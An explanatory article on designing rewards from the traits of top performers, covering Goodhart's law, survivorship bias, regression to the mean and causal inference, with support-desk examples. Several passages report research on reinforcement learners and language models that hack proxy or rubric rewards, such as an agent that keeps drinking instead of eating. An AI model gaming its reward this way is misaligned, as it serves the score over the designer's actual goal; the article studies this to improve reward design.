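# Building reward functions from the observed traits of successful performers

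## What does it mean to reward the traits of successful performers?

Rewarding the traits of successful performers means studying people, teams or programs that do a job well, listing what they have in common, and rewarding others for showing the same features. Managers do this when they turn the habits of their best salespeople into targets for everyone. Engineers do it in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to score higher. In both cases, the designer of the reward wants a result, such as sales or won games, but rewards the traits of those who achieved it.

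In an invented example, the manager of a software company's telephone support desk notices that the best agents have shorter calls than everyone else. Their calls are shorter because they know the product, so they recognise a fault from the customer's first description and go straight to the fix. The manager has no easy way to reward product knowledge, but the phone system logs the length of every call, so the manager starts to reward short calls.

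### Definitions

A *trait* is a measurable feature of how a performer acts, such as the length of a call, the number of passes per move, or the number of words in an answer. The *true objective* is the result the designer wants, such as a solved problem at the support desk.

A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. An agent who always asks for the error code first is following a policy, and so is a chess program. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. A *reward function* scores behaviour during training by assigning a number to each pair of state and action. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

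A *proxy reward* is a reward function that stands in for the true objective and agrees with it only in part. The definition has to require some agreement, because otherwise any score would qualify. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the behaviour of an existing policy, the *reference policy*. This is the ordinary behaviour in which someone observed the correlation. In their example, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. A designer who wants to cut total commuting time might reward average speed, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive as they usually do. That correlation may not hold once the cars start driving differently. Laidlaw and colleagues call it *reward hacking* when a learner maximises the proxy and ends up with less of the true reward than the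 reference policy achieved.

A *trait-based reward* is a proxy reward built from traits seen in successful performers. Short calls at the support desk are one.

### Why not just reward success?

The standard textbook says to do exactly that. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, quote the advice of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A trait-based reward scores the how. (Sutton and Barto break their own rule in one of their example programs, as Booth and colleagues point out, by adding a bonus for exploring.)

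The advice is hard to apply because success is often rare and late. A beginner who loses every game scores zero each time, so the scores don't show which games they played better. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists delayed reward as a separate obstacle, because an action's influence appears weak when the reward it determined comes much later. Researchers call working out which action earned the result *credit assignment*.

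Working out which steps deserve credit has become harder as tasks have become longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts the typical task for a language-model agent (a program that browses, runs code and uses other tools) at ten to more than a hundred turns. In one software-engineering set-up, the average was about 64. With a single score at the end, a wrong tool call on turn 3 draws the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps that follow it. The support desk has the same problem over a longer period, since a customer who cancels in March may be reacting to a bad call in January.

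The objective is also hard to write down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly. Even "solved problem" leaves unclear whether a fix counts if the fault comes back in a week, or if the agent got rid of the customer with a refund.

Results can also be hard to measure. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a support operation with more than 5,000 agents, who answered technical questions by text chat. The researchers could calculate chat length for every agent from the logs, but they could find out whether problems had been solved for only some of the agents, because subcontractors held much of that information.

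So designers look for something they can score at every step, mostly by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. The same team then gave 30 experts a toy problem in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. An agent that has drunk is closer to eating, so a designer might naturally add some reward for not being thirsty. This kind of *shaped reward* (extra reward for intermediate steps) helps many learning algorithms solve the problem faster. But if the reward for "hungry, not thirsty" is as high as the reward for being fed, the best policy is to go to the water and keep drinking. Even on this grid, 53% of the experts wrote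 a reward function whose best policy was significantly different from the behaviour they intended. Booth and colleagues think some of these errors arose because the experts graded how good each situation was, while the algorithm added the grades up over time.

### The procedure

Building a reward from the traits of good performers takes four steps. The numbers for the support desk are invented.

1. Pick the successful. The manager ranks forty agents by the problems they solved last year and takes the top five.
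2. List what they share. Their calls average six minutes, against ten for the whole desk, and they address customers by name.
3. Weight the traits. The general form is R = w1·trait1 + w2·trait2 + ..., where R is the reward and each weight w sets how much a trait counts. The manager gives one point for every minute under ten and two points for using the customer's name.
4. Train or pay on the total. A typical call by one of the top five earns 4 + 2 = 6 points.

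Solved problems decided whom the manager studied in step 1. By step 4 they have dropped out of the formula.

Developers of language models now use a very similar sum. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), a language model uses a good reference answer to a medical or scientific question to draft between 7 and 20 criteria for answers to that question. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. A second model checks which criteria a new answer meets, and the reward is the total weight of those criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria. These criteria are closer to the true objective than call length is, because many of them concern what a correct answer must contain and because they are specific to the question. When Gunjal and colleagues instead used one fixed list of general virtues,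 such as being concise, for every question, the trained model did worse.

### Results, actions and goals

A designer who admires the top five agents could do other things with them than reward their traits.

The manager could ignore how people work and pay them for each problem they solve. This corresponds to the formula with a single criterion, "is the problem solved?", and a weight of 1, as Gunjal and colleagues note for questions with a checkable answer. Paying this way brings back all the difficulties of relying on results that are late, rare and costly.

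New agents could instead copy the top five outright, saying what they would say in each situation. For programs, this is *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to reproduce a demonstrator's actions without a reward function. In a comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained to copy expert answers scored 20.4% on a set of medical conversations, while the best version trained on criteria scored 35.9%. However, the test also grades answers by lists of criteria, which may well favour a model trained on such lists.

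The last option is to work out what the top five are trying to achieve and reward that. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by using the demonstrator's behaviour to infer the reward function they seem to be maximising. An observer who saw these agents spend forty minutes on a call about a strange fault would conclude that they were trying to fix the problem, not keep calls short.

### How it fails

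The manager's bonus for short calls can go wrong in at least three ways. First, the manager studied only the top five agents, so he could not see whether the five worst also have short calls, which they may if they give up quickly. Second, the top agents solve problems and finish calls quickly because they know the product, and hurrying does not give an agent that knowledge. Third, agents can shorten their calls by hanging up. Under the manager's formula, an agent who says the customer's name and hangs up after thirty seconds earns 9.5 + 2 = 11.5 points, nearly double what the experts get.

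Mainelli (2005) describes a similar case in *The Perverse and The Reverse*, a London lecture on bad measures. A financial services firm tied helpline bonuses to a target for minutes per customer. Agents "mysteriously found that the call had come to an end" when a customer wanted something slow, such as a mortgage. Customers rang back several times and then closed their accounts, so the helpline appeared more popular while the firm lost customers. Mainelli names no firm and gives no figures, so this is an anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible.

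This problem is generally called *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart coined it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the version of it that had tracked national income most steadily. The relationships then broke down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the version the bank had picked. Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, ranging from simple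 noise in the measure to deliberate manipulation.

Goodhart's law is an informal observation, not a theorem. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation. Still, the pattern keeps appearing, including in the newest way of rewarding the traits of successful performers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on weighted criteria. Judges who scored by the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the model from before the training.

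### When it works

The practice can also succeed, and the support operation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied is some evidence of this. A software supplier built an AI assistant from past support conversations, each labeled with whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the firm considered that agent a top performer. The supplier looked for the patterns that best predicted solved problems and short handling times. The assistant then suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore.

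Chats became 3.8 minutes (9%) shorter. If anything, the share of problems solved rose slightly, by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, and customer satisfaction barely changed. Agents solved 14% more problems per hour (15% in the journal version, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond 2025, also titled *Generative AI at Work*). Newer and less skilled agents gained the most. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

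The assistant passed on what good agents say, including their product knowledge, so a novice received some of what makes calls short. This differs from a bonus for short calls, and the difference probably matters. The best agents in this trade often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes time at the start but saves it later by keeping them off the wrong problem. A manager who rewarded a quick first answer would have trained agents out of that habit.

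Whether a trait is safe to reward depends partly on which cases the designer looked at. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes how the supplier's system learned from millions of conversations, including unsuccessful ones.

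## What can be learned from studying only those who succeeded?

The manager of the support desk listed the habits of the five best agents and never looked at the other thirty-five. This is *selection on the outcome*, which means choosing cases to study because they succeeded, and so missing failures with the same traits. From the top five, the manager learns what share of successful agents have short calls. Before rewarding short calls, he needs to know what share of agents with short calls are successful, which can be very different.

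### Bayes' rule and the missing failures

In symbols, the manager has P(trait | success), the probability that a successful agent has the trait. He wants P(success | trait), the probability that an agent with the trait is successful. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(success | trait) = P(trait | success) × P(success) / P(trait)

P(success) is the base rate of success, here 5 agents in 40, or 12.5%. P(trait) is the share of all agents who have short calls. The manager can't work this out from the top five, because it includes the failures:

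P(trait) = P(trait | success) × P(success) + P(trait | failure) × P(failure)

Suppose all five top agents have short calls, so that P(trait | success) is 1. If no other agent has short calls, every agent with short calls is a top agent. If fifteen others have them too, the probability that an agent with short calls is a top agent falls to 5 in 20, or 25%. If all forty agents have them, the probability is 12.5%, the same as for an agent picked at random. The manager's notes on the top five would be identical in all three cases.

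Studying only those who succeeded can lead people to credit a trait that is just as common among those who failed. Jerker Denrell, a researcher on organisations, tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth, but nobody would call that the secret of their success (Krakovsky, 2004). The football analyst Charles Reep made a less obvious version of this mistake when he favoured short passing moves because most goals came from them, even though most moves are short anyway.

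Small groups of winners also share traits by coincidence. Suppose half the desk drinks tea, which has no effect on the work. The chance that all five top agents drink tea is about 2.4%, so a manager who checks a hundred such habits can expect to find two or three that all five share. CSSLab (2022), a research group in Philadelphia, writes that almost any feature can seem linked to success as long as some successful examples have it.

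Knowing that examples are biased doesn't seem to protect people from being misled by them. In a large randomised experiment, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, showed people examples of successful firms. Some participants saw only firms whose founders had dropped out of college, and others saw only firms whose founders had graduated. The participants then bet on a new firm, with a financial incentive to bet according to their beliefs. They acknowledged that the examples were biased, but still drew wrong conclusions from them.

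### Why risky practices look good

Studying failures is especially important when a trait makes results more variable. In an invented example, 500 firms are bold and 500 are cautious. A bold firm gains or loses 10 with equal chance, and a cautious firm gains or loses 2. Any firm that loses more than 5 closes.

| | Firms at the start | Firms that close | Survivors | Average result, all firms | Average result, survivors |
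| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 500 | 250 | 250 | 0 | +10 |
| Cautious | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Among the survivors, bold firms do better by 10 points, and the biggest gainers are all bold. But if all the cautious firms became bold, the average would still be 0, and half of them would close.

Bayes' rule doesn't fully solve this problem. If success means gaining more than 5, then half the bold firms succeed and none of the cautious ones do, so P(success | trait) is higher for bold firms. That probability would be the right one to use for a designer who needs one spectacular winner and doesn't care about the losers. A designer who cares about the average also needs to know how much the failures lost.

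*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) argues that organisations learn by watching other organisations but can only watch those that still exist, and that books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of these. Denrell's model shows that risky practices can then seem to improve performance among the survivors even if they are unrelated to performance in the full population.

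The argument also applies to practices that aren't obvious gambles. Putting all of a firm's money into one product is risky in this sense, because the results vary more than those of a firm with ten products, and so is acting without good information. According to Denrell, concentrated investment will appear better than diversified investment to observers of existing firms, and unreliable, uninformed practices will appear better than reliable, informed ones.

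Krakovsky writes that Denrell was at a seminar on people who had founded several companies when the speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell realised that a founder would need the same traits to fail spectacularly, since someone who gives up early or can't raise money won't lose very much. He makes a similar point about the advice to focus on one core business, which authors base on successful companies that did so, although Kodak and Xerox were also focused and struggled.

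Failures are missing partly because unsuccessful firms close or change their approach, and companies promote managers with good results and dismiss those with bad ones. An ambitious manager who copies the people at the top may be taking risks that ended other people's careers. Bestselling business writers narrow the sample further by picking a few excellent firms. Some "best practices" experts told Denrell that they hadn't looked at failures "because we're interested in success". AI developers make a similar selection when they train a model only on an agent's successful runs.

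The model shows that selection can make a worthless practice look valuable, but it can't show how much of a particular correlation comes from selection. In the table above, the whole effect comes from the closures. If firms could survive a loss of 10, both groups of existing firms would average 0. Some bold practices may also be good ones. Denrell concedes that even with the failures included, the data are noisy and have too many variables to identify clear causes. He thinks the main benefit of including them is learning what doesn't work.

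Denrell says that people describe the same decision as visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly. A designer who gathers traits from interviews or press reports could therefore find a difference between winners and losers that exists only in the descriptions.

### Regression to the mean

Even with a complete record of the failures, the people at the top of a ranking are a biased sample, because they tend to be lucky as well as good. Suppose that agents solve 100 problems a month on average, and that skill and luck each account for half the variance between agents in any one month. An agent solves 140. The best guess is that 20 of the extra 40 came from skill, so the forecast for next month is 120. The general formula is:

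expected next result = average + r × (this result − average)

Here r is the variance due to skill divided by the total variance, which is 0.5 in the example. The formula assumes that skill and luck both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that luck is independent from month to month. Less extreme results tend to follow extreme ones because extreme luck rarely repeats, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

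People often invent a cause when extreme results are followed by more ordinary ones. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Liu and De Rond, 2016), a review of research on luck in management, describes a boss who rewards good performance and punishes bad performance. Results usually fall after the reward and rise after the punishment, so the boss may conclude that being nasty works. The same error could mislead someone who pays a bonus to last month's top five performers and then checks whether it helped.

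Ordinary regression to the mean shrinks the gaps between people but keeps them in order. The agent who solved 140 problems has a forecast of 120, and an agent who solved 130 has a forecast of 115. *Huge success in business is largely based on luck* (Liu, 2020) reports cases where the order reverses. Liu analysed 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to reach only about 40 to 45. Acts that had reached 22 to 30 had the best predicted next position.

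Liu found a similar reversal among companies. Firms growing by more than 34% a year had lower expected growth the next year than firms growing by 32% to 34%. The second band is narrow, so the exact cut-offs deserve some caution. The Independent's *Coming second place means you win in the end, according to scientist* also reports that Liu found that, among 7,000 listed US companies, the best performers of one year did worse in the next than the firms that had come second. The newspaper attributes this to regression to the mean, but that alone would not make the best performers do worse than the firms that had been behind them.

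### Why the very top may be less skilled

Denrell and Chengwei Liu proposed an explanation in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012). They simulated five million players in a game of 50 rounds, each ending in success or failure. Every player had a skill level and a *dependency*, meaning how much the result of one round raised the chance of the same result in the next.

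The most skilled players averaged about 40 successes, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. Above that level, skill fell as the number of successes rose, so the players with 50 successes were less skilled, though still fairly good. The Independent puts the skill of the top finishers about five percentage points below that of players further down the ranking.

Two invented players show how this can happen. Anna wins 90% of rounds, and each round is independent of the last. Her chance of winning all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Ben has only a 60% chance of winning when his skill decides the round. His skill decides the first round, but each later round has a 98% chance of repeating the previous result and only a 2% chance of depending on his skill. After a win, his chance of winning the next round is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 99.2%. His chance of winning all 50 is 0.6 × 0.992^49,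 or about 40%.

So a perfect score is roughly 80 times as likely for Ben as for Anna, although she is much more skilled. Anna will usually finish with around 45. Ben also has a 22% chance of losing every round, and someone who studies only perfect scores would never see those games. An extreme score mostly indicates that early luck carried over. Denrell describes it as a sign of strong "rich-get-rich" dynamics rather than exceptional skill.

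The result depends on players differing in how strongly one round's outcome affects the next, in a way the observer can't see. If every round were independent, more successes would always indicate more skill. Outside simulations, though, earlier success often affects later success. A well-known product attracts more customers, and a salesperson with a good first year may get better accounts in the second. Denrell and Liu (2021), in *When reinforcing processes generate an outcome-quality dip*, show that when buyers respond to past popularity as well as quality, products of medium popularity can also be worse than less popular ones.

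Lasting luck can cause the same problem without any feedback between rounds. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates an industry of 50 firms. Each new firm has an equal chance of high skill (1) or low skill (0), and its performance is its skill plus a luck term that it draws once and keeps for life. In every period, the worst-performing 10% of firms leave and new ones replace them.

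When luck came from a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms rose over time. When it came instead from a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which produces huge values far more often, the share rose at first but later fell back almost to its starting point of 50%. Firms that had survived 100 rounds of selection were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

Bayes' rule explains the difference. If luck is normally distributed with variance 1, a performance of 3 is about 12 times as likely for a skilled firm as for an unskilled one, so a firm with that result has a 92% chance of being skilled. The chance approaches 100% as performance rises. With the long-tailed distribution, a performance of 3 is only twice as likely for a skilled firm, which gives a 67% chance. At a performance of 100 the chance falls to 50.5%, because any firm would need enormous luck to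 reach it and one extra point of skill makes almost no difference.

### How selection hides or reverses a correlation

Selecting on success can also change how a trait relates to a result within the selected group. The table below shows 100 invented people, each with two scores from 0 to 2, one for how well they performed in their sport as children and one for how well they performed as adults.

| | Adult 0 | Adult 1 | Adult 2 | Average adult score |
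| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 0 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Early 1 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Early 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1.52 |

Across everyone, better children become better adults. The gap in adult score between the best and worst children is 1.03.

Suppose a researcher studies only people with an adult score of at least 1. Their average adult scores, from the lowest early score to the highest, are 1.23, 1.42 and 1.67. The gap shrinks to 0.44 because the sample excludes everyone with an adult score below 1, an effect called *restriction of range*.

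Suppose instead that people enter the sample if their early and adult scores add up to at least 3. The ten people with an early score of 1 all have an adult score of 2, because they need it to qualify. The thirty with an early score of 2 have an average adult score of 1.67. Within the sample, then, people with higher early scores have lower adult scores on average. Statisticians call this *collider bias*, where a collider is something that two other factors both influence. Here, the collider is entry to the sample. The same process can create a correlation between two traits that are unrelated in the general population.

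Prominent researchers have found no relationship between cognitive or physical ability and skill in expert samples. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, think restriction of range explains many claims that abilities don't matter among experts, because expert samples cover only the top end of the range, where the relationship is hard to detect. A designer who trusted those samples might leave a valuable trait out of a reward.

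Luck also matters more after selection. Liu and De Rond point out that removing weak competitors reduces the differences in skill but not the role of chance. If skill has a standard deviation of 10 and luck has one of 5, skill accounts for 80% of the variance in results. If selection cuts the standard deviation of skill to 3, skill's share falls to 26%. Comparing the best of an elite group with the rest of that group is therefore a poor way to find out what makes people good.

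These effects are central to a current dispute. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on science, music, chess and sport. Earlier studies, mostly of young and sub-elite performers, had found that strong early performance and plenty of practice in one discipline generally predicted better performance later. The review found the opposite pattern among the best adults. They had improved gradually and practised more than one discipline, and those who reached the highest peaks had tended to perform less well early on.

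A youth academy might respond by rewarding slow starts and broad practice. The Marginal Revolution post *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raised the possibility that the review had conditioned on a collider, and noted that short players do quite well in today's NBA. Short men have a poor chance of becoming professional players, and those who do are probably exceptional in other ways, so their success is no reason for a coach to look for short children.

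*Selektions bias* (2025), a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, quotes a reply in which the statistical critic Michel Nivard makes the argument formally. He argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population, and that the negative slope among the elite is a "mechanical consequence of selection". This assumes, as an explanation on The Common Reader points out, that getting into the elite samples depends on both early and adult performance.

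In the table, selecting on adult performance alone weakened the relationship but didn't reverse it. It reversed only when early performance was also assumed to help people into the sample separately, as it might if selectors favour former junior stars. The critics have therefore shown that selection could produce the negative correlation, so the correlation is bad evidence for holding talented children back. Whether selection produced all of it depends on how each study chose its athletes, scientists and musicians.

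Base rates matter here too. Another critique, on the aggregator Bubbles, states that elite young performers are 40 times as likely as the general population to become top adults. That is compatible with most top adults not having been elite children. Bayes' rule can be rearranged as:

P(success | trait) / P(success) = P(trait | success) / P(trait)

If one child in a thousand is an elite performer, and elite children are 40 times as likely as the average child to become top adult performers, then 4% of top adults were elite children. A study of the top adults would find few former prodigies, even though being a prodigy greatly improved a child's chance of reaching the top.

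### When studying winners is still useful

Winners are more misleading when luck plays a larger role and when the group is more exclusive. In a simple model of investors published by the CFA Institute, luck accounts for only 5% of success. Of the investors in the top quarter by performance, 97% are also in the top quarter by skill. For the top tenth, the figure is 94%. But even in this model, investors need a great deal of luck to reach the top 1% or 0.1%.

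This suggests studying a fairly broad group of good performers instead of a few stars. Repeated results also help, as long as the luck is new each time. When Denrell and colleagues let their firms draw fresh luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with the long-tailed distribution, because each period was a separate test. Similarly, three good years amount to several tests of a support agent if the customers changed, but to something closer to one test if the agent kept the same easy customers throughout.

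Studying winners can also disprove claims about what success requires. If one top agent has long calls, short calls aren't necessary. Showing that a trait is necessary is harder. Even if all five top agents share it, as many as 45% of successful agents in general could lack it, at the usual 95% confidence level. And a necessary trait may not be worth rewarding if the failures have it too. Still, watching the top agents is a sensible way to come up with ideas. For example, they may seem to ask more questions before attempting a fix, and the manager can then check whether the other agents do the same.

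Sometimes we can estimate how a trait relates to success without finding any failures, by comparing the trait's frequency among those who succeeded with its frequency in the whole population. Liu and De Rond report that in every elite group of Canadian ice hockey players that researchers have studied, at least 40% were born between January and March. About a quarter of the population is born in those months, so children with these birthdays are at least 1.6 times as likely as the average child to reach the elite.

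Even this correct calculation doesn't give a coach a trait to reward. Canadian youth leagues group children by calendar year, so those with January birthdays are the oldest. They tend to be bigger and stronger, so coaches choose them more often, and they get better training and more games. Liu and De Rond expect that if the leagues moved the cut-off to 1 July, many of today's professionals would have had other careers.

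## Does the trait cause the success or only accompany it?

Birth month is correlated with success in Canadian hockey across the whole population, not only among professionals. A correlation can therefore remain even when the failures are included. Suppose the manager of the support desk now has records for everyone who has worked there, and agents with short calls still solve more problems. Whether to reward short calls depends on why they are correlated with solving more problems.

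### Three explanations for a correlation

The trait may cause the success. An agent who asks for the error code at the start of a call finds the fault sooner, so a reward for asking should lead to more solved problems.

Success may cause the trait. Agents who have solved thousands of problems tend to sound confident, but a bonus for sounding confident would make agents sound that way without helping them solve more problems. In American football, teams that are already ahead run the ball to use up the clock, so a high rushing total is partly a result of winning.

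A *common cause* may produce both the trait and the success, as when product knowledge shortens calls and solves problems. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a medical example in which researchers searched electronic health records for the best predictors of a future stroke. The list included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed who had received a stroke diagnosis, and people who see doctors more often tend to receive more diagnoses of every kind. Avoiding colonoscopies would not make a patient less likely to have a stroke.

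These explanations can also be true together. Short calls might help a little by keeping customers patient, while most of the correlation comes from product knowledge. Rewarding short calls would then help, but much less than the manager would expect from his records.

### Observing a trait and changing it

P(success | trait) is the probability of success among agents who happen to have the trait. If someone intervenes to give agents the trait, their probability of success is P(success | do(trait)), where "do" marks the intervention. Rewarding a trait is an attempt to change it, so the designer needs the second probability, but records of ordinary behaviour supply the first.

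Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and water from either makes the pavement slippery. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, and so about the rain, but someone who switches it on does not. In a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, switching the sprinkler on by hand removes the arrow from season to sprinkler and leaves the others in place.

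At the support desk, suppose that half the agents know the product. Of those who do, 80% have short calls and 90% meet the target for solved problems. Of those who don't, 20% have short calls and 30% meet the target. Call length itself has no effect. Four in five agents with short calls then know the product, so:

P(success | short calls) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

If the manager makes everyone keep calls short, half of the agents with short calls know the product, as in the desk as a whole:

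P(success | do(short calls)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%

That is the share who met the target before he intervened. In his records, only 42% of agents with long calls met the target, so he would expect a large benefit from a change that has no effect.

### The same data from different causes

The problem is just as bad when the trait varies by degree. Let S be an agent's skill, with mean 0 and variance 1. Success is Y = 2S + noise, and the trait is T = S + noise. The two noise terms each have variance 1 and are independent of each other and of skill.

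An analyst who can't see skill, S, fits a line that predicts Y from T. Its slope is the covariance of T and Y divided by the variance of T. The covariance is 2, because skill is all that T and Y share, and the variance of T is 1 + 1 = 2. The slope is 1, so an agent with one more unit of the trait has, on average, one more unit of success. But T doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so Y doesn't change if the manager raises everyone's T by one unit by decree.

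Collecting more data gives a more precise estimate of the association between the trait and success, but it doesn't show whether the trait causes the success. With 100 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.76 to 1.24, and with 10,000 it runs from 0.98 to 1.02.

If all the quantities follow a normal distribution, very different causes can produce exactly the same data:

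| | Trait | Success | Slope of Y on T | Change in Y if everyone's T rises by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common cause | T = S + noise (variance 1) | Y = 2S + noise (variance 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Trait causes success | T = noise (variance 2) | Y = T + noise (variance 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Success causes trait | T = 0.4Y + noise (variance 1.2) | Y = noise (variance 5) | 1 | 0 |

In every row, T has a variance of 2, Y has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 2. No statistical test on T and Y alone could distinguish the rows.

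The slope of 1 is still the right number for some purposes. A manager who must choose between two existing agents, and knows nothing else about them, should prefer the one with more of the trait, whichever row is true. Such traits work well for picking people who don't know about them, which may be why people trust them so readily and then use them to change people.

### Why good predictors can be bad targets

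Designers with many candidate traits often train a model to predict success and then look at which traits the model relies on most. This finds traits that help predict success but don't necessarily cause it.

Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* how much a trait's importance as a predictor can differ from its effect on the outcome. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product, so they knew each feature's true effect, and trained a model to predict who would renew. The three most important features were the customer's discount, the advertising money spent on them, and the number of bugs they had reported.

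A model of customer renewals predicted that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. Reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one slightly reduced it, but people who need the product use it more and bother to report its faults. The model also gave discounts a negative effect, although their real effect was small and positive, because salespeople offered the largest discounts to customers who seemed likely to leave. A company that took these results as advice would conclude that adding bugs and cutting discounts would increase renewals, when both would reduce them.

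Advertising also had no effect on renewals. It went mainly to heavy users and customers with a recent upgrade, and both groups tended to renew anyway. The model was biased towards simple explanations, so it used advertising as a single stand-in for several real causes. It estimated the economy's effect correctly because, in the simulation, the economy was unrelated to the other features and to any unmeasured factors.

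Importance scores can be misleading even without a hidden common cause. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reports simulations of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. When some features were more strongly correlated with each other than others were, pure-noise features had the highest average importance scores over 1,000 runs.

"Important" also has several meanings. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define each one by the condition under which a feature is unimportant: it carries no information about the result, it adds no information to what the other features carry, leaving it out doesn't make predictions worse, changing it doesn't change the model's output, or intervening on it doesn't change the result. A designer can use only the last meaning to decide whether to reward a trait. In the common-cause row of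 the table, the trait carries information about success on its own, but it adds none for someone who already knows the agent's skill, and it has no causal effect.

Someone might reply that a designer should simply use causes for everything, because causes are more reliable. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested a version of this idea on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Models that used every available feature beat models that used only causal ones in all 16, including on groups of people that the models had not trained on. Adding effects of the target to its causes also improved predictions on new groups. High blood pressure, for instance, helps a model to identify people with diabetes because diabetes raises the risk of it, but treating the blood pressure doesn't cure the diabetes. A team that selects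 features for accuracy is therefore likely to end up with many that would be useless to reward. (A program that learns by copying can be misled in a similar way, for example by learning to brake whenever the dashboard's brake light is on.)

### What it takes to find the causes

If the manager can measure the common cause, he can *adjust* for it by comparing agents who are alike in that respect. Among agents who know the product, those with short calls and those with long calls both meet the target 90% of the time. Among the others, both meet it 30% of the time. In symbols, with z standing for each level of product knowledge:

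P(success | do(trait)) = Σ P(success | trait, z) × P(z)

The formula weights each level of knowledge by how common it is across the whole desk, rather than among agents with the trait. It gives the right answer only if z covers every common cause of the trait and success.

Controlling for a rough measure of the common cause leaves much of the error in place. In the linear example, suppose the manager gives agents a product test with score M = S + noise, where the noise again has variance 1. The best prediction of success from both measures is (2/3)T + (2/3)M. The apparent effect of the trait falls only from 1 to 0.67, although the true effect is 0.

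Dillon and colleagues used a more flexible form of adjustment, *double machine learning*, on the advertising figures. One model predicts advertising from its possible causes, and another predicts renewal from the same features. The analyst then checks whether the two models' errors are correlated. With this method, they correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal. The same method can't settle the question about bug reports, because nobody in the example measures how much each customer needs the product.

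Adjusting for every variable in the database can make the estimate of a trait's effect worse. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) examines whether adjusting for a given variable helps in each of 17 small causal graphs. Adjusting for a *mediator*, a step through which the trait has its effect, hides that effect. For example, if asking more questions helps agents solve problems by leading them to the correct diagnosis, then comparing only agents who made the correct diagnosis will show no benefit from asking questions.

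Adjusting for something that the trait and the success both influence creates a false relationship, for the same reason that selecting on a collider does. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a guide for researchers in physics education, gives an example in which the true effect is 0.20, but adjusting for a common result of the two variables changes the estimate to −0.19. At the support desk, customer satisfaction might be a common result, since customers may like both a short call and a solved problem. A manager who compares only equally satisfied customers could conclude that a helpful habit does harm.

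The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) generally advises against adjusting for anything that comes after the trait. But Cinelli and colleagues give examples of later variables that are harmless to adjust for, and of an earlier one that is harmful. An analyst therefore can't rely on timing alone and needs to know, or assume, which variables cause which.

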